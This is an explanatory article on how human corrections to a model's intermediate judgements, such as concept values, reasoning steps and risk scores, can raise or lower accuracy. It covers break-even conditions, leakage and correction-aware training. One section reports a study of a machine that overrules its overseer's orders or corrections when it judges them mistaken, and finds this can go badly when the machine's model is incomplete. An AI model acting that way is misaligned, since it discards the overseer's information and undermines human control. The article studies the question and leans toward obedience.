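# When human corrections to a model's intermediate judgements help and when they mislead

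## What it means to correct an intermediate judgement

Some AI systems produce readable judgements on the way to an answer and let a person change them. For example, one model that grades knee arthritis from x-rays first predicts features that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and then grades severity from those features alone. Suppose it gives a knee a high grade and lists a bone spur that a radiologist recognises as an artefact of the image. She changes that entry to "absent", and the model recalculates and lowers the grade. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to argue for models whose middle stage a person can edit.

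The bone spur entry is an *intermediate judgement*, which is a value, statement or step that a system produces between its input and its final output, and that a person can read and change. An ordinary neural network also computes many numbers between input and output, but nobody can read "bone spur" directly from them. Even where researchers find a combination of numbers that tracks bone spurs, it is unclear how to change that feature without changing others. A *correction* is a person's replacement of an intermediate judgement, whether or not the replacement is right, so a radiologist who deletes a real spur has also made a correction. This is broader than the everyday meaning because a definition that assumed success would beg the question of when corrections help. The usual technical term is "intervention". The *overseer* is the person who reviews the intermediate judgements and may correct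 them.

### How a concept bottleneck model works

The x-ray grader is a *concept bottleneck model*, which first predicts named features of the input, called concepts, and then predicts the answer from them. One function, $g$, maps the input $x$ (here, the pixels) to a list of concept values, $\hat{c} = g(x)$. Another, $f$, maps that list to the answer, so that $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$. The knee model has ten concepts, and its answer is a grade between 0 and 3. Since $f$ never receives the x-ray, the pixels can affect the grade only through those ten values, which are the bottleneck.

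Each training example must include an x-ray, its true concept values and its true grade. Developers can then fit the two functions separately, training $f$ on the true concept values. They can also fit $g$ first and train $f$ on its predictions, or fit both together, trading errors in the concepts against errors in the grade. The choice affects correction because it determines what kind of values $f$ is trained on. Separate fitting trains $f$ only on true values, which a good correction supplies, while the other two methods adapt $f$ to the output of $g$, including its mistakes.

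A correction leaves both functions as they are. The overseer replaces one entry in $\hat{c}$, which gives an edited list $\tilde{c}$, and the computer runs $f$ again to get $\tilde{y} = f(\tilde{c})$. With made-up weights, suppose that

$$f = 0.3 + 1.2 \times \text{spur} + 0.8 \times \text{narrowing}$$

and that $g$ has put the spur at 0.9 and the narrowing at 0.5. The grade is 0.3 + 1.08 + 0.40 = 1.78, or about 2. The radiologist sets the spur to 0, and the grade drops to 0.70, or about 1. The narrowing stays at 0.5 throughout, because $g$ does not run again. If the same artefact had pushed up both values, she would have to correct both.

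The edit changes a value in the model, and its effect on the prediction does not show what causes the disease. Koh and colleagues point out that swelling may accompany arthritis without causing it. If the model misses a patient's swelling, entering the true value can make the predicted grade more accurate, even if physically causing a knee to swell would not cause arthritis.

Some models that report concepts don't allow corrections in this sense. If a network predicts the concepts and the grade separately from the same x-ray, editing a concept doesn't change the grade, because the grade isn't computed from the concepts. If $f$ receives both the concepts and the x-ray, an edit can change the grade, but the grade may still reflect the old judgement because $f$ can recover it from the x-ray.

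### Reasoning steps, plans and scores

Language models write their intermediate judgements in prose. A reasoning model produces a chain of thought before its answer, and several systems let the user edit it. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, which displays the chain as a tree of topics. A user who wants ideas for a spring holiday can delete the branch on beaches, rewrite a step or add a new one, and the model writes its answer from the edited tree. In *Deep Interaction* (2026), the user rewrites a faulty step and the model reasons on from there. Current models have no built-in way to pause after each step, so developers have to imitate one by joining separate runs. Users can also correct a model's plan. Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps* describes a research plan that the user can edit before the research starts, and according to Anthropic's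 course page *plan mode*, the model Claude cannot edit any files until an engineer accepts its plan. In all of these systems, the edited text corresponds to $\tilde{c}$ and the rest of the model's run to $f$. The correspondence is loose in one respect, because the model usually still has the original question as input when it writes the answer, just as the grader receives both the concepts and the x-ray, so the answer need not follow the edited step.

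A score or forecast can also feed a later decision. A shop's software forecasts next week's umbrella sales, a planner who knows about an outdoor festival raises the figure, and the shop orders to match the raised figure. Sometimes a program makes the later decision. *Typed Decision Models* (2026) describes language models that answer a fixed set of questions with a probability for each permitted option. Ordinary code then ranks, routes or holds back cases using those probabilities. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) observe in *Measuring What Matters* that such a system is a concept bottleneck model, in which the questions are the concepts and the code is $f$. When a person takes the place of the code, nobody can write $f$ down or rerun it, and the same score may lead to different decisions on different days.

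### Overrides, training labels and feedback

The radiologist could have skipped the features and entered a grade of 1. This would override the final answer without using $f$, but she would need to know the answer already. Correcting intermediate judgements is most attractive when the overseer doesn't know the answer. For example, someone looking at a photograph of a bird can often see the colour of its wing without any idea which of 200 species the bird belongs to.

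Annotators also rewrite or mark the steps of a model's working so that a later version of the model can learn from them, which doesn't change the case in hand. The distinction between this and correcting a judgement is sometimes unclear. *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025) describes a loop in which an annotator finds the faulty step in a solution, inserts a hint there and has the model resume, repeating this until the solution is acceptable or the budget runs out. Each round closely resembles a correction, but the developers want the finished solution as an example of good reasoning, so a bad hint has different consequences. The developers can discard the solution before anyone relies on it, but if they miss the problem, they train it into every later answer.

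A user who writes "I think the date in your second step is wrong" gives feedback without editing the step. The model then generates a new response, which may fix the date, keep it, or change something else as well. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) calls correcting the model through dialogue inefficient and error-prone when the chain of reasoning is long, and proposes an editor like the "Track Changes" function of a word processor. The user can then remove the wrong date before the model continues.

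The radiologist might also switch the spur off to see how much the grade depends on it, then switch it back on. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, count this kind of what-if probing among the main attractions of concept bottleneck models. It uses the same mechanism as a correction, but she has not replaced the model's judgement with her own.

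### A risk score that a caseworker sees before deciding

Child welfare work in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is a hard case for these distinctions. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, a call screener and a supervisor decide whether to open an investigation. Since August 2016 they have also seen a computer-generated risk score. The county Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as an estimate of how likely a child is to experience harm within two years, which staff use alongside their own experience. *Better Together?* (2025) reproduces the display of one such child-protection tool, where three children on a referral have scores of 16, 15 and 17, and the screen displays the 17 prominently.

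Whether the score is an intermediate judgement depends on what counts as the system. If the system is only the software, the score is its final output, and a screener who declines to investigate a high-scoring family has overridden it. The score becomes an intermediate judgement if the system is the whole screening procedure, including staff, because the final output is then the decision whether to investigate. Under this wider definition, a screener corrects the score when, for example, she sees a 17, realises that many of the records behind it concern a relative who moved out years ago, and treats the referral as if it were a 10, though she changes the value only in her head.

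Correcting an input and overriding a recommended decision are easier to distinguish from correcting an intermediate judgement. Allegheny County DHS's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) explains that screeners check the report against official data and add missing household members before they generate a score. These screeners are correcting an input. Skirzyński and colleagues draw a similar line for skin photographs, between changing the predicted value of a feature and retouching the picture until the detector finds the feature, though they call both interventions. At the end of the process, the screening tool flags some referrals for investigation by default. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) says the flag does not oblige anyone to investigate. A supervisor who goes against it is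 overriding a recommended decision.

The wider reading is arguably more useful. The score matters only because it affects the decision, and a screener who discounts it for a good reason is doing what the radiologist did. She may well have such a reason, because she has *private information*, meaning relevant facts that the overseer has and the model lacks. The score summarises administrative records, while call workers also know what the caller told them, as *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes.

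However, a record of scores and decisions does not show whether a screener mentally lowered the score or ignored it. She also sees the score before she decides, so her own view of the family is not independent of it. Evidence from tools of this kind can show whether people depart from a score at the right moments, but very little about what a model does with a corrected value, because the model never receives one.

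### The argument for correction

The reasoning behind all these designs is simple enough. A person notices something that the model got wrong and fixes it, the model then has better material to work with, and better material makes for a better result. Spelled out, this takes four premises:

1. The system makes good use of a right value.
2. The value the person inserts is right.
3. The person changes wrong judgements and leaves right ones alone.
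4. The person ends up trusting the system as far as it deserves.

Any one of them can fail while the other three hold.

Correcting a value helps only if the model uses the right value well. In the formula above, the spur has a weight of 1.2. If training had left that weight near zero, correcting the spur value would have almost no effect on the grade. *Leakage* does more harm. It occurs when a model's concept values carry information about the answer beyond what the concepts mean. Suppose $g$ puts the spur at 0.9 in severe cases and at 0.6 in mild ones, although both kinds of knee have a spur, and $f$ has learned to use the difference. An overseer who enters 1 has given the right value but removed the information about severity, so the grade may get worse. If the list has no entry for a feature that matters, every value on it can be right and the answer still wrong, which leaves the overseer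 nothing to correct.

An overseer can be right that a judgement is wrong and still replace it with another wrong one. Suppose the model reports no narrowing of the joint, and the radiologist correctly sees some but enters "severe" when the truth is "mild". This cannot happen with a yes-or-no concept, since the only alternative to a wrong value is the right one. It can happen with a scale or free text, and free text leaves the most room for it. Koh and colleagues avoid the problem by using *oracle corrections*, simulated corrections that take the true value from the dataset instead of from a human. They acknowledge that this is optimistic for the bird photographs, because it assumes that experts never misidentify a feature.

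**The right choice of what to change.** A person can insert only right values and still miss most of the errors. How much the missed errors affect the answer depends on $f$. Skirzyński and colleagues use a Sudoku checker with 27 yes-or-no concepts, one for each row, column and block, and the board is valid only if all 27 hold. Suppose the board is valid but the model has marked two rows as broken. If an overseer fixes only one of them, the correction is right but the answer is still wrong. If the model instead got all 27 right, one mistaken change would make it call a valid board invalid. (With yes-or-no concepts, changing a right judgement always means inserting a wrong value, so in this case this premise and the previous one fail together.) The same mistake would not change the answer on a board with several broken rules.

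Trust is usually considered appropriate when people rely on the system when it is right and on themselves when it is wrong, a standard Pang and colleagues take from earlier research. According to Bogani and colleagues, people assume that seeing and editing concepts encourages such trust, but it could just as well undermine it. A radiologist who has fixed one spur may feel that she has checked the whole case and accept a grade that is wrong for another reason. Or she may see a glaring mistake in a concept that hardly affects the grade, decide that the model is no good, and reject a right answer. If a person makes the final decision, either mistake harms the current case. If the corrected answer goes straight into use, her trust cannot affect that case, but it still affects how carefully she looks at the next one.

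## How accurate an overseer must be for corrections to help

An overseer who fixes most of a model's errors can still make its judgements less accurate overall. If the model is usually right, she reviews far more right judgements than wrong ones, and she may change any of the right ones to wrong. The outcome depends on the *repair rate*, $r$, which is the share of wrong items that correction makes right, and the *damage rate*, $d$, which is the share of right items that correction makes wrong. The items can be judgements or final answers, which need to be counted separately. Replacing one wrong value with another is not a repair, so $r$ depends on both whether she notices an error and whether she knows the right value.

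### The break-even condition

Suppose that a share $a$ of the judgements is right before review. The overseer leaves a share $1-d$ of these right, and she makes a share $r$ of the others right. Accuracy after review is therefore

$$a(1-d) + (1-a)r.$$

Subtracting $a$ gives the change, $(1-a)r - ad$, which is repairs minus damage. It is positive exactly when

$$\frac{r}{d} > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

If an overseer repairs 60% of a model's wrong judgements ($r = 0.6$) and damages 5% of its right ones ($d = 0.05$), whether she helps depends on how often the model is right. Out of 1,000 judgements from a model that is right 90% of the time, she repairs 60 of the 100 wrong ones and damages 45 of the 900 right ones, so accuracy rises to 91.5%. If the model is right 97% of the time, she repairs 18 of 30 and damages about 48 of 970, so accuracy falls to about 94%. Her corrections raise accuracy only if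 $r/d$, which is 12, exceeds the model's ratio of right to wrong judgements. That ratio is 9 in the first case and about 32 in the second, and she breaks even when the model is right about 92% of the time.

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same condition for language models that revise answers, and *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) had already separated the two rates for models that revise their own answers. The formula follows from arithmetic, but $r$ and $d$ are hard to estimate.

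An overseer can be less accurate than the model and still improve it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula for the accuracy of a person who forms a view and then sees an AI's answer. If the answers are yes-or-no and the person's errors are independent of the AI's, the formula shows where the repair rate $r$ and the damage rate $d$ come from. The person repairs a wrong judgement when her own view is right and she sticks to it, and damages a right one when her view is wrong and she sticks to it. Suppose she would be right 80% of the time alone and, when she and the model disagree, she holds firm in 75% of the cases where she is right and 25% of those where she is wrong. Then $r = 0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.6$ and $d = 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.05$. These are the rates in the worked example, so she improves a model that is more accurate than she is. She can do this because she has some ability to tell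 when to back down; if she always held firm, accuracy would be 80% whatever the model did. The independence assumption is optimistic, though, because a blurred x-ray, for example, is likely to mislead both her and the model.

### Why a better model needs a more selective overseer

The required ratio rises with the model's accuracy, from 3 at 75% to 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. Since $r$ cannot exceed 1, an overseer who damages more than one in 19 right judgements from a model that is right 95% of the time lowers accuracy overall, even if she repairs every error.

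One of Reitich's experiments, in which a second language model, Mistral, took the place of the overseer, shows how much a model's starting accuracy matters. Llama 3.2, a small open model, solved 83.8% of 500 arithmetic problems alone. It then tried them again with a worked solution from Mistral in view. This repaired 32 of its 81 wrong final answers but damaged 114 of its 419 right ones, so accuracy fell by 16 points. By the formula, the same repair and damage rates would have added 16 points to a model that started at 35%. This is only an illustration, since Reitich found that the rates vary with the task and with the information the model receives.

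Accuracy before and after review doesn't show how often the reviewer corrects wrong answers or how often it makes right answers wrong. Reitich re-examines a published test in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 maths problems and its score fell from 191 to 183. GPT-4 may have corrected none of its nine wrong answers and made eight right answers wrong, or corrected all nine and made 17 right answers wrong.

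An overseer can become readier to reject work without getting better at finding errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) finds that the form of the record shown to language models acting as overseers can have this effect. They were already catching the errors, so the extra rejections fell on correct work, which in the terms used here raises $d$ and leaves $r$ unchanged. When the model is more accurate, the overseer should instead require stronger evidence before each change. If a model is right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no judgement, the overseer should change its answer only on evidence that is at least nine times as likely to appear when the answer is wrong as when it is right. At 97%, the evidence should be about 32 times as likely.

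So far we have held $r$ fixed as the model improves, which is probably too optimistic. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), people checked matches proposed by commercial face-recognition software. At the strictest setting, where the software makes the fewest false matches, they caught less than half the share of false matches that they caught at looser settings. The review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes a similar pattern, the "automation conundrum", in which more reliable automation makes its supervisor less likely to notice a problem and step in effectively. If this holds generally, an overseer's ratio falls as the model improves, even though she needs a higher one.

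### From judgements to final answers

The same formula works for final answers, provided that both rates count final answers. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, report the figures needed to check it. Their model classifies the 50,000 test photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, by way of 4,751 concepts. For each photograph, they raised the value of every concept labelled as present and ran the classification again. With a mild increase, this repaired 41.08% of the wrong answers and damaged 2.67% of the right ones. Accuracy rose from 81.74% to 87.06%, as the formula gives:

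$$0.8174 \times (1 - 0.0267) + 0.1826 \times 0.4108 = 0.8706.$$

The break-even ratio at that starting accuracy is about 4.5, and the mild edit achieved 15.4. Larger increases, using exactly the same labels, did worse. (One unit here is the value that only a tenth of the model's positive concept readings exceed.)

| Increase | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers damaged | Ratio | Accuracy after |
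|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 units | 41.08% | 2.67% | 15.4 | 87.06% |
| 1 unit | 51.06% | 7.80% | 6.5 | 84.69% |
| 2 units | 52.81% | 17.28% | 3.1 | 77.26% |

The strongest edit repaired the most errors but still lowered accuracy, because the damage grew much faster than the repairs. On a harder dataset of bird photographs, the mild edit repaired 60.67% of wrong answers and damaged 9.92% of right ones, raising accuracy from 76.46% to 83.16%.

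These edits came from the dataset's concept labels, which were produced by an object detector, not a person. People who audited a sample of the labels agreed with 90.7% of those that marked a concept as present. But for the training photographs, Shi and colleagues had the detector look only for concepts associated with the photograph's true class. If they labelled the test photographs in the same way, the labels contained information about the true class, and an overseer who doesn't know the class should expect a smaller gain.

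*Carry-through* connects the two levels. It is how far a change in an intermediate judgement changes the final answer in the intended direction. Take the simplest case, with one judgement per answer. Let $k_r$ be the chance that repairing the judgement also repairs the answer, and $k_d$ the chance that damaging the judgement also damages the answer. The condition for review to improve the answers becomes

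$$\frac{r}{d} > \frac{k_d}{k_r} \cdot \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

If a right correction is as likely to repair the final answer as a wrong one is to damage it, that likelihood affects how much review matters but not whether it helps. A model whose answers rarely change when its judgements are corrected gains little from right corrections and loses little from wrong ones. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) finds that the concept bottleneck models that gained more from right corrections also lost more from wrong ones. But when an answer depends on many judgements at once, a wrong correction is often more likely to damage it than a right one is to repair it.

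### Chains in which every step must be right

Some answers are right only if every judgement behind them is right, as with the 27 checks on a valid board in the Sudoku task of Skirzyński and colleagues. If each of $m$ judgements is wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others, the chance that a chain contains at least one error is

$$1 - (1-e)^m.$$

If each judgement has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 24% of chains of 27 judgements contain an error, and at 3%, about 56% do. When Skirzyński and colleagues lowered the resolution of their images, each kind of judgement became only a few percentage points less accurate, but the share of boards with at least one wrong judgement rose from a quarter to more than half.

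An overseer's errors also compound over a chain of steps. Suppose the model gets all 27 steps right and the overseer wrongly changes 1% of right steps. She then spoils about 24% of these perfect chains. If she also repairs 60% of wrong steps, whether she helps depends on how often the model errs. Her corrections raise the share of fully correct chains from 44% to 55% if the model errs on 3% of steps, but lower it from 76% to 69% if the model errs on 1%.

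Real errors tend to cluster, because one bad photograph can spoil several judgements. As a result, fewer chains contain errors than the formula predicts, but the chains with errors have more of them. This makes the overseer's job harder in one way, since correcting only one of three errors in a chain achieves nothing.

### When a machine may decline a correction

In all these cases the system accepts whatever the overseer enters, but it could instead treat her corrections as evidence and sometimes reject them. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines what a machine would gain from doing this and when the gain disappears.

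In their model, a human repeatedly orders a robot (their word for any autonomous system) to take an action, and the robot chooses whether to obey. Both have the same goal, but only the human knows how much each feature of an outcome is worth. She makes mistakes, and bad mistakes are rarer than slight ones. The probability that she gives an order is proportional to $\exp(v/\beta)$, where $v$ is the order's value to her and a larger $\beta$ means more random orders. An obedient robot can never do better than her orders. Another kind of robot estimates what she values from all her orders so far and takes the action that is best on that estimate. Milli and colleagues call the difference in expected value between its action and her order the *autonomy advantage*.

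They prove that the advantage is never negative for a robot that has a correct model of the human and makes the best use of it. Obeying is always one of the robot's options, so its best choice cannot be worse than obeying. Always obeying is the best policy only if the human never errs. Otherwise, the robot can gain by sometimes disobeying. As it learns, it comes to follow her only when her order is the best one. The eventual gain is larger when her orders are worse, although the robot also learns more slowly from worse orders. In the accounting above, such a robot blocks damaging corrections and lets repairs through, so $d$ falls and $r$ doesn't.

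All this depends on the robot's model being correct. Suppose a car chooses routes using a model of its owner that contains only speed and cost. She usually orders the fastest route, but sometimes orders a slower one because a passenger with a bad back can't take the rough road. The car's model has no feature for road surface, so the car treats her order as a mistake and overrules it. In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and that the autonomy advantage could turn negative, meaning plain obedience would have been better. Extra, irrelevant features didn't cause this harm, and neither did a wrong estimate of how error-prone the human is, at least for a robot that picks whichever values make the human's orders most likely.

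Milli and colleagues also propose a test for whether the robot's model is missing features. The robot obeys for an initial period, ten orders in their simulation, and checks whether its own method would have followed each order if that order were its only evidence. With the right features, it nearly always would. If it often would not, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. In the simulation, this test recovered much of what robots with missing features had lost and did not make the others worse off. They conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to follow an order, but should err towards obedience for now.

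That advice fits intermediate judgements. One of the best reasons to correct a model is that the overseer has information the model has no feature for. A system that filters out corrections it rates as implausible would tend to discard corrections based on that information first. The case for filtering is stronger when the overseer has no information beyond the model's and makes occasional slips. Even then, the proof assumes random mistakes, whereas people's mistakes often follow a pattern, and Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real humans do not fit their model of error.

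### The overseer's time

None of these conditions charges anything for the overseer's attention. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, put a price on it. A person can accept an AI's answer or solve the problem herself. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs $m$, and solving costs a further $t$ in time and effort. If the AI is right with probability $p$ and she is right with probability $h$, accepting is worth $p - (1-p)m$ and solving is worth $h - (1-h)m - t$. She should accept when

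$$p \geq h - \frac{t}{1+m}.$$

With $t = 0.5$ and $m = 1$, even a person who is never wrong should accept any answer that is at least 75% likely to be right. If the penalty for a mistake is $m = 9$ instead, the threshold rises to 95%.

*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) uses a similar model but treats the result as a problem, because people may rationally accept an AI's answer even when they are more accurate than the AI. The two views are compatible, since saving effort makes sense if $t$ and $m$ reflect the full burden on everyone concerned. But if the overseer bears the effort and a patient is harmed by the mistake, the overseer will accept the AI's answer too often.

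The net gain per judgement reviewed is $(1-a)r - ad$, which has to be weighed against the effort of checking. In the first worked example, with the model at 90%, the gain is 0.015, or one net improvement for every 67 judgements checked. At a minute per check, each improvement takes over an hour, which may be worthwhile for cancer scans but not for holiday photographs. Each improvement also takes more checks as models get better. A flawless overseer makes one repair per ten checks when the model is right 90% of the time and one per hundred when it is right 99% of the time. Keeping the overseer attentive may also cost more. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises with the AI's accuracy.

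Reviewing only the uncertain judgements saves time and makes the break-even condition easier to meet, because $a$ is then the model's accuracy on those judgements alone. For example, the model that is right 97% of the time might mark 100 of its 1,000 judgements as uncertain, 20 of them wrong. The overseer with $r = 0.6$ and $d = 0.05$ made this model worse when she reviewed everything. If she reviews only the uncertain 100, she repairs 12 and damages 4, which raises overall accuracy to 0.978 for a tenth of the work. However, she never sees the other ten errors, which the model did not mark as uncertain.

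## Whether the model makes good use of a right value

When the overseer enters only true values, whether the answers improve depends on the model and on which values she corrects. Researchers can test this with such corrections, called oracle corrections, and all the results in this section come from them. Although oracle corrections are close to a best case, some models get worse with them.

### How training affects the response to correction

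Koh and colleagues ran early tests of this kind on the knee x-ray model, correcting the concepts in a fixed order they had worked out on separate x-rays. Correcting the first two of the ten concepts cut the root mean square error (RMSE), a measure of typical error that gives large errors extra weight, from above 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. Because most of the true values came from a single radiologist, they thought that one radiologist working with the model might outperform either alone, but added that only careful studies with people could establish this.

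The gain depended on how they had trained the model. They call the three methods *independent* (fitting $f$ and $g$ separately), *sequential* (fitting $g$ first) and *joint*. Joint training minimises

$$L_{\text{grade}} + \lambda L_{\text{concepts}},$$

where the two terms measure the errors in the grade and in the concepts, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concept errors count. Before any correction, the independent model was slightly the worst of the three, with an RMSE of 0.435 against 0.418 for the others. After correction of all ten concepts it was the best, probably because its $f$ had learned from true values and the others had adapted to the estimates of $g$.

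Joint training can also go wrong when it gives too little weight to making the concept values match their meanings. When Koh and colleagues set this weight, $\lambda$, to 0.01, the model still graded knees well, but the number in the "spur" position no longer tracked spurs closely, and inserting the true values made the grades slightly worse.

The format of the values also affects how much correction helps. In the sequential and joint bird models, $f$ receives raw scores with no upper or lower limit, so there is no obvious number to enter for "present". Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the scores from training, and correction helped these models less than the independent one. They then rebuilt the joint model so that $f$ received probabilities between 0 and 1. Correction worked better, but the share of birds misidentified without correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

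On the knee task, for reasons that remained unexplained, correction helped less when $f$ was a simple weighted sum than when it was a small neural network, although the two versions were about equally accurate before correction. A developer therefore can't infer how well a model will respond to correction from its accuracy on either concepts or answers, and has to test this by inserting true values and checking the answers.

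### Choosing which values to correct

A person rarely has time to check every concept. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) compares several ways of choosing which concepts to correct first. The bird model has 112 yes-or-no concepts. When concepts were picked at random, it took 43 corrections per photograph to halve the share of misidentified birds. It took only 12 when the researchers started with the concepts whose predicted probability was closest to 0.5, where the model is least certain.

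The difference between picking concepts at random and picking them by uncertainty is large because most of the model's concept values are already right. The bird models of Koh and colleagues got about 3% of concepts wrong, or roughly four out of 112, so an overseer who picks at random spends nearly all her effort confirming correct values. The gap narrows if she can settle a whole group of related concepts at once, for example by naming the wing colour instead of answering a separate question about each colour. She then needs 11 of the 28 groups if she picks at random and 7 if she picks by uncertainty.

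An uncertain value may not matter to the answer, so Shin and colleagues also tried ranking concepts by how much correcting each one was expected to change the prediction. For each concept, the computer runs $f$ with the value set to 0 and again with it set to 1, and weights the two changes by how probable each value is. This method did best on photographs of skin disease, although its lead over random choice was smaller there. Ranking the concepts for a bird takes 226 runs of $f$, or about 7 milliseconds at their measured speed. A person needs about 0.7 seconds to label one concept, so the extra computing is worthwhile.

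They also found that a fixed number of corrections helped more when they gave more of them to the hard photographs in a batch than when they gave every photograph the same number.

### Missing features and tidied labels

Choosing which concepts to correct cannot make up for a missing concept that the answer depends on. Shin and colleagues tested this by hiding concepts in artificial data. Correction brought the error down to zero when the list was complete, but with half the concepts hidden, the error was still around 13% after they had corrected all the others.

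Their real datasets differed in the same way. Correcting every concept removed all errors on the birds, but on the skin photographs, where the model used 22 concepts to separate benign from malignant conditions, the error stayed at about 29%.

The perfect score on the birds is largely due to how researchers prepare the labels. Because the original labels are noisy, Koh and colleagues, and many others after them, gave all birds of a species the same values by majority vote. If most crows in the dataset have black wings, every crow gets "black wings", whatever its photograph shows. An oracle that inserts these values supplies facts about the species, and a complete list of those facts can be enough to identify the species.

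When Shin and colleagues trained and corrected a model without the majority vote, correcting concepts at random or by uncertainty no longer reduced the error. Using the true labels to find the worst concept errors and fix them first still reduced it, but by less than with the vote, and the error began to rise again after about ten corrections.

A real overseer describes the bird in front of her, even if it is unusual for its species. Most black terns in the dataset have black underparts, but some have white ones. A model trained on majority labels learns that black terns have black underparts, so an overseer who truthfully enters "white" may push it away from the right species. In that case, she would have to enter "black", which is false, to get the right answer. Shin and colleagues point out that the same could happen with people, for instance if a model guessed their occupations using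 "race" as one of its concepts.

Researchers also often set the concepts for a part of a bird to zero when that part is out of sight. This did even more damage. Shin and colleagues took photographs for which the model had predicted every concept correctly, so correction should have changed nothing. As they "corrected" more concepts under this rule, the error rose to more than seven times its starting level. Zero means "absent", so the rule marked a tern with hidden wings as not having black wings. An interface for real overseers needs a "can't tell" option that leaves the model's value in place.

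### Leakage

On the skin photographs, correction reduced the error only for the independently trained model. Under sequential and joint training it raised the error, whichever concepts Shin and colleagues chose to correct. For joint training they tried four weights on concept accuracy, but none helped. They suspected that leakage caused the increase in error.

The earlier example, where $g$ puts the spur at 0.6 in mild knees and 0.9 in severe ones, shows how much a right correction can reduce accuracy. Suppose 100 knees have a spur, half of them grade 1 and half grade 3, and the spur is the only concept on the list. If $f$ has learned to answer 3 when the value is above 0.75 and 1 when it is below, it grades all 100 knees correctly before any correction.

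Now a radiologist checks each x-ray, sees the spur and enters 1. Every value is closer to the truth, but 1 is above 0.75, so every knee gets grade 3, which is wrong for the 50 mild ones. An independently trained $f$ would have received a 1 for all 100 knees during training and could not have learned to tell them apart. If it gave them all the same grade, it would get 50 right with or without the correction. In this example, leakage adds 50 right answers and the correction removes them.

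Espinosa Zarlenga reviews the history of this problem in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026). Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that concept values expressed as probabilities or scores can carry information about the answer and about other concepts. Havasi and colleagues were among those who argued in 2022 that a correction may overwrite this hidden information, with unpredictable results.

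The simplest defence is to round each value to 0 or 1 before $f$ receives it, which would turn both 0.6 and 0.9 into 1. Shin and colleagues found that rounding made models less accurate before any corrections, though well-chosen corrections soon narrowed the gap. More recent work penalises leakage during training instead. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), the accuracy of models trained this way rises steadily with each group of concepts corrected, while models with rounded values start far lower and gain little from the first few corrections. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a penalty that cut a measure of leakage about the answer by 30% and roughly halved the error in the concepts. It also treats a fall in accuracy under correction as a sign of leakage, because it means the model was relying on information that the correction removed.

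### Leakage poisoning

Removing leakage can lower accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) trained bird models on a quarter of the usual concepts. A standard concept bottleneck model identified 56.5% of the birds. A concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector (a long list of numbers) and so has room for extra information, identified 74.4%.

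This second design also keeps a correction from overwriting the extra information. For each concept, $g$ computes one vector for "present" and one for "absent" and mixes them according to the predicted probability. A correction selects one of the two. Because $g$ computed both from the photograph, the selected vector still contains any extra information it carried before the correction.

The drawback is that the extra information may be misleading when a photograph is unlike those used in training, and no correction can remove it. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this *leakage poisoning*. They added black and white specks to up to a tenth of each test image's colour values and then corrected every concept. The embedding model was still much less accurate on the speckled photographs than on clean ones. The standard model was equally accurate on both, because once someone has entered all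 the concepts, nothing from the photograph reaches $f$. This matters in hospitals, because a doctor's corrections would be most valuable on a poor-quality scan.

Their remedy, MixCEM, splits each concept's vector into a fixed part, which is the same for every image, and a part computed from the image. It multiplies the second part by $1 - H(p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the concept and $H$ is its entropy, a measure of uncertainty that runs from 0 to 1:

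$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

At $p = 0.99$ the model keeps about 92% of the image-specific part, at $p = 0.9$ about 53%, and at $p = 0.5$ none. Noise tends to make the concept predictions less certain, so the model keeps less of the image-specific part when noise is likely to have corrupted it. Training also rewards correct answers based on the fixed parts alone, so that $f$ learns to answer without the image-specific parts.

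On clean bird photographs with a quarter of the concepts, MixCEM and the embedding model were both 74.5% accurate. Under noise, MixCEM gained the most on animal photographs with only a tenth of the concepts. Its accuracy there after correction was up to about 48% better than the embedding model's and up to about 41% better than that of a version trained with simulated corrections.

The protection is partial. With 5% of the pixels in the bird photographs corrupted, MixCEM identified only 29.7% of birds before correction, compared with 24.1% for the embedding model. Correction did not always restore MixCEM to its accuracy on clean images. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues note that an expert can't correct a feature if the noise makes it unrecognisable to her too, and some of the poisoning may remain. MixCEM presumably also protects less against a change that leaves the model confident and wrong,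 since the image-specific part then keeps most of its weight.

### Training the model to expect corrections

If a model handles corrections badly because it has rarely encountered them, developers can include them in training. Concept embedding models already did this in a simple way, by replacing randomly chosen concepts with their true values during training. IntCEM, an intervention-aware version from 2023, simulates sequences of corrections and penalises wrong answers more heavily after the corrections than before them.

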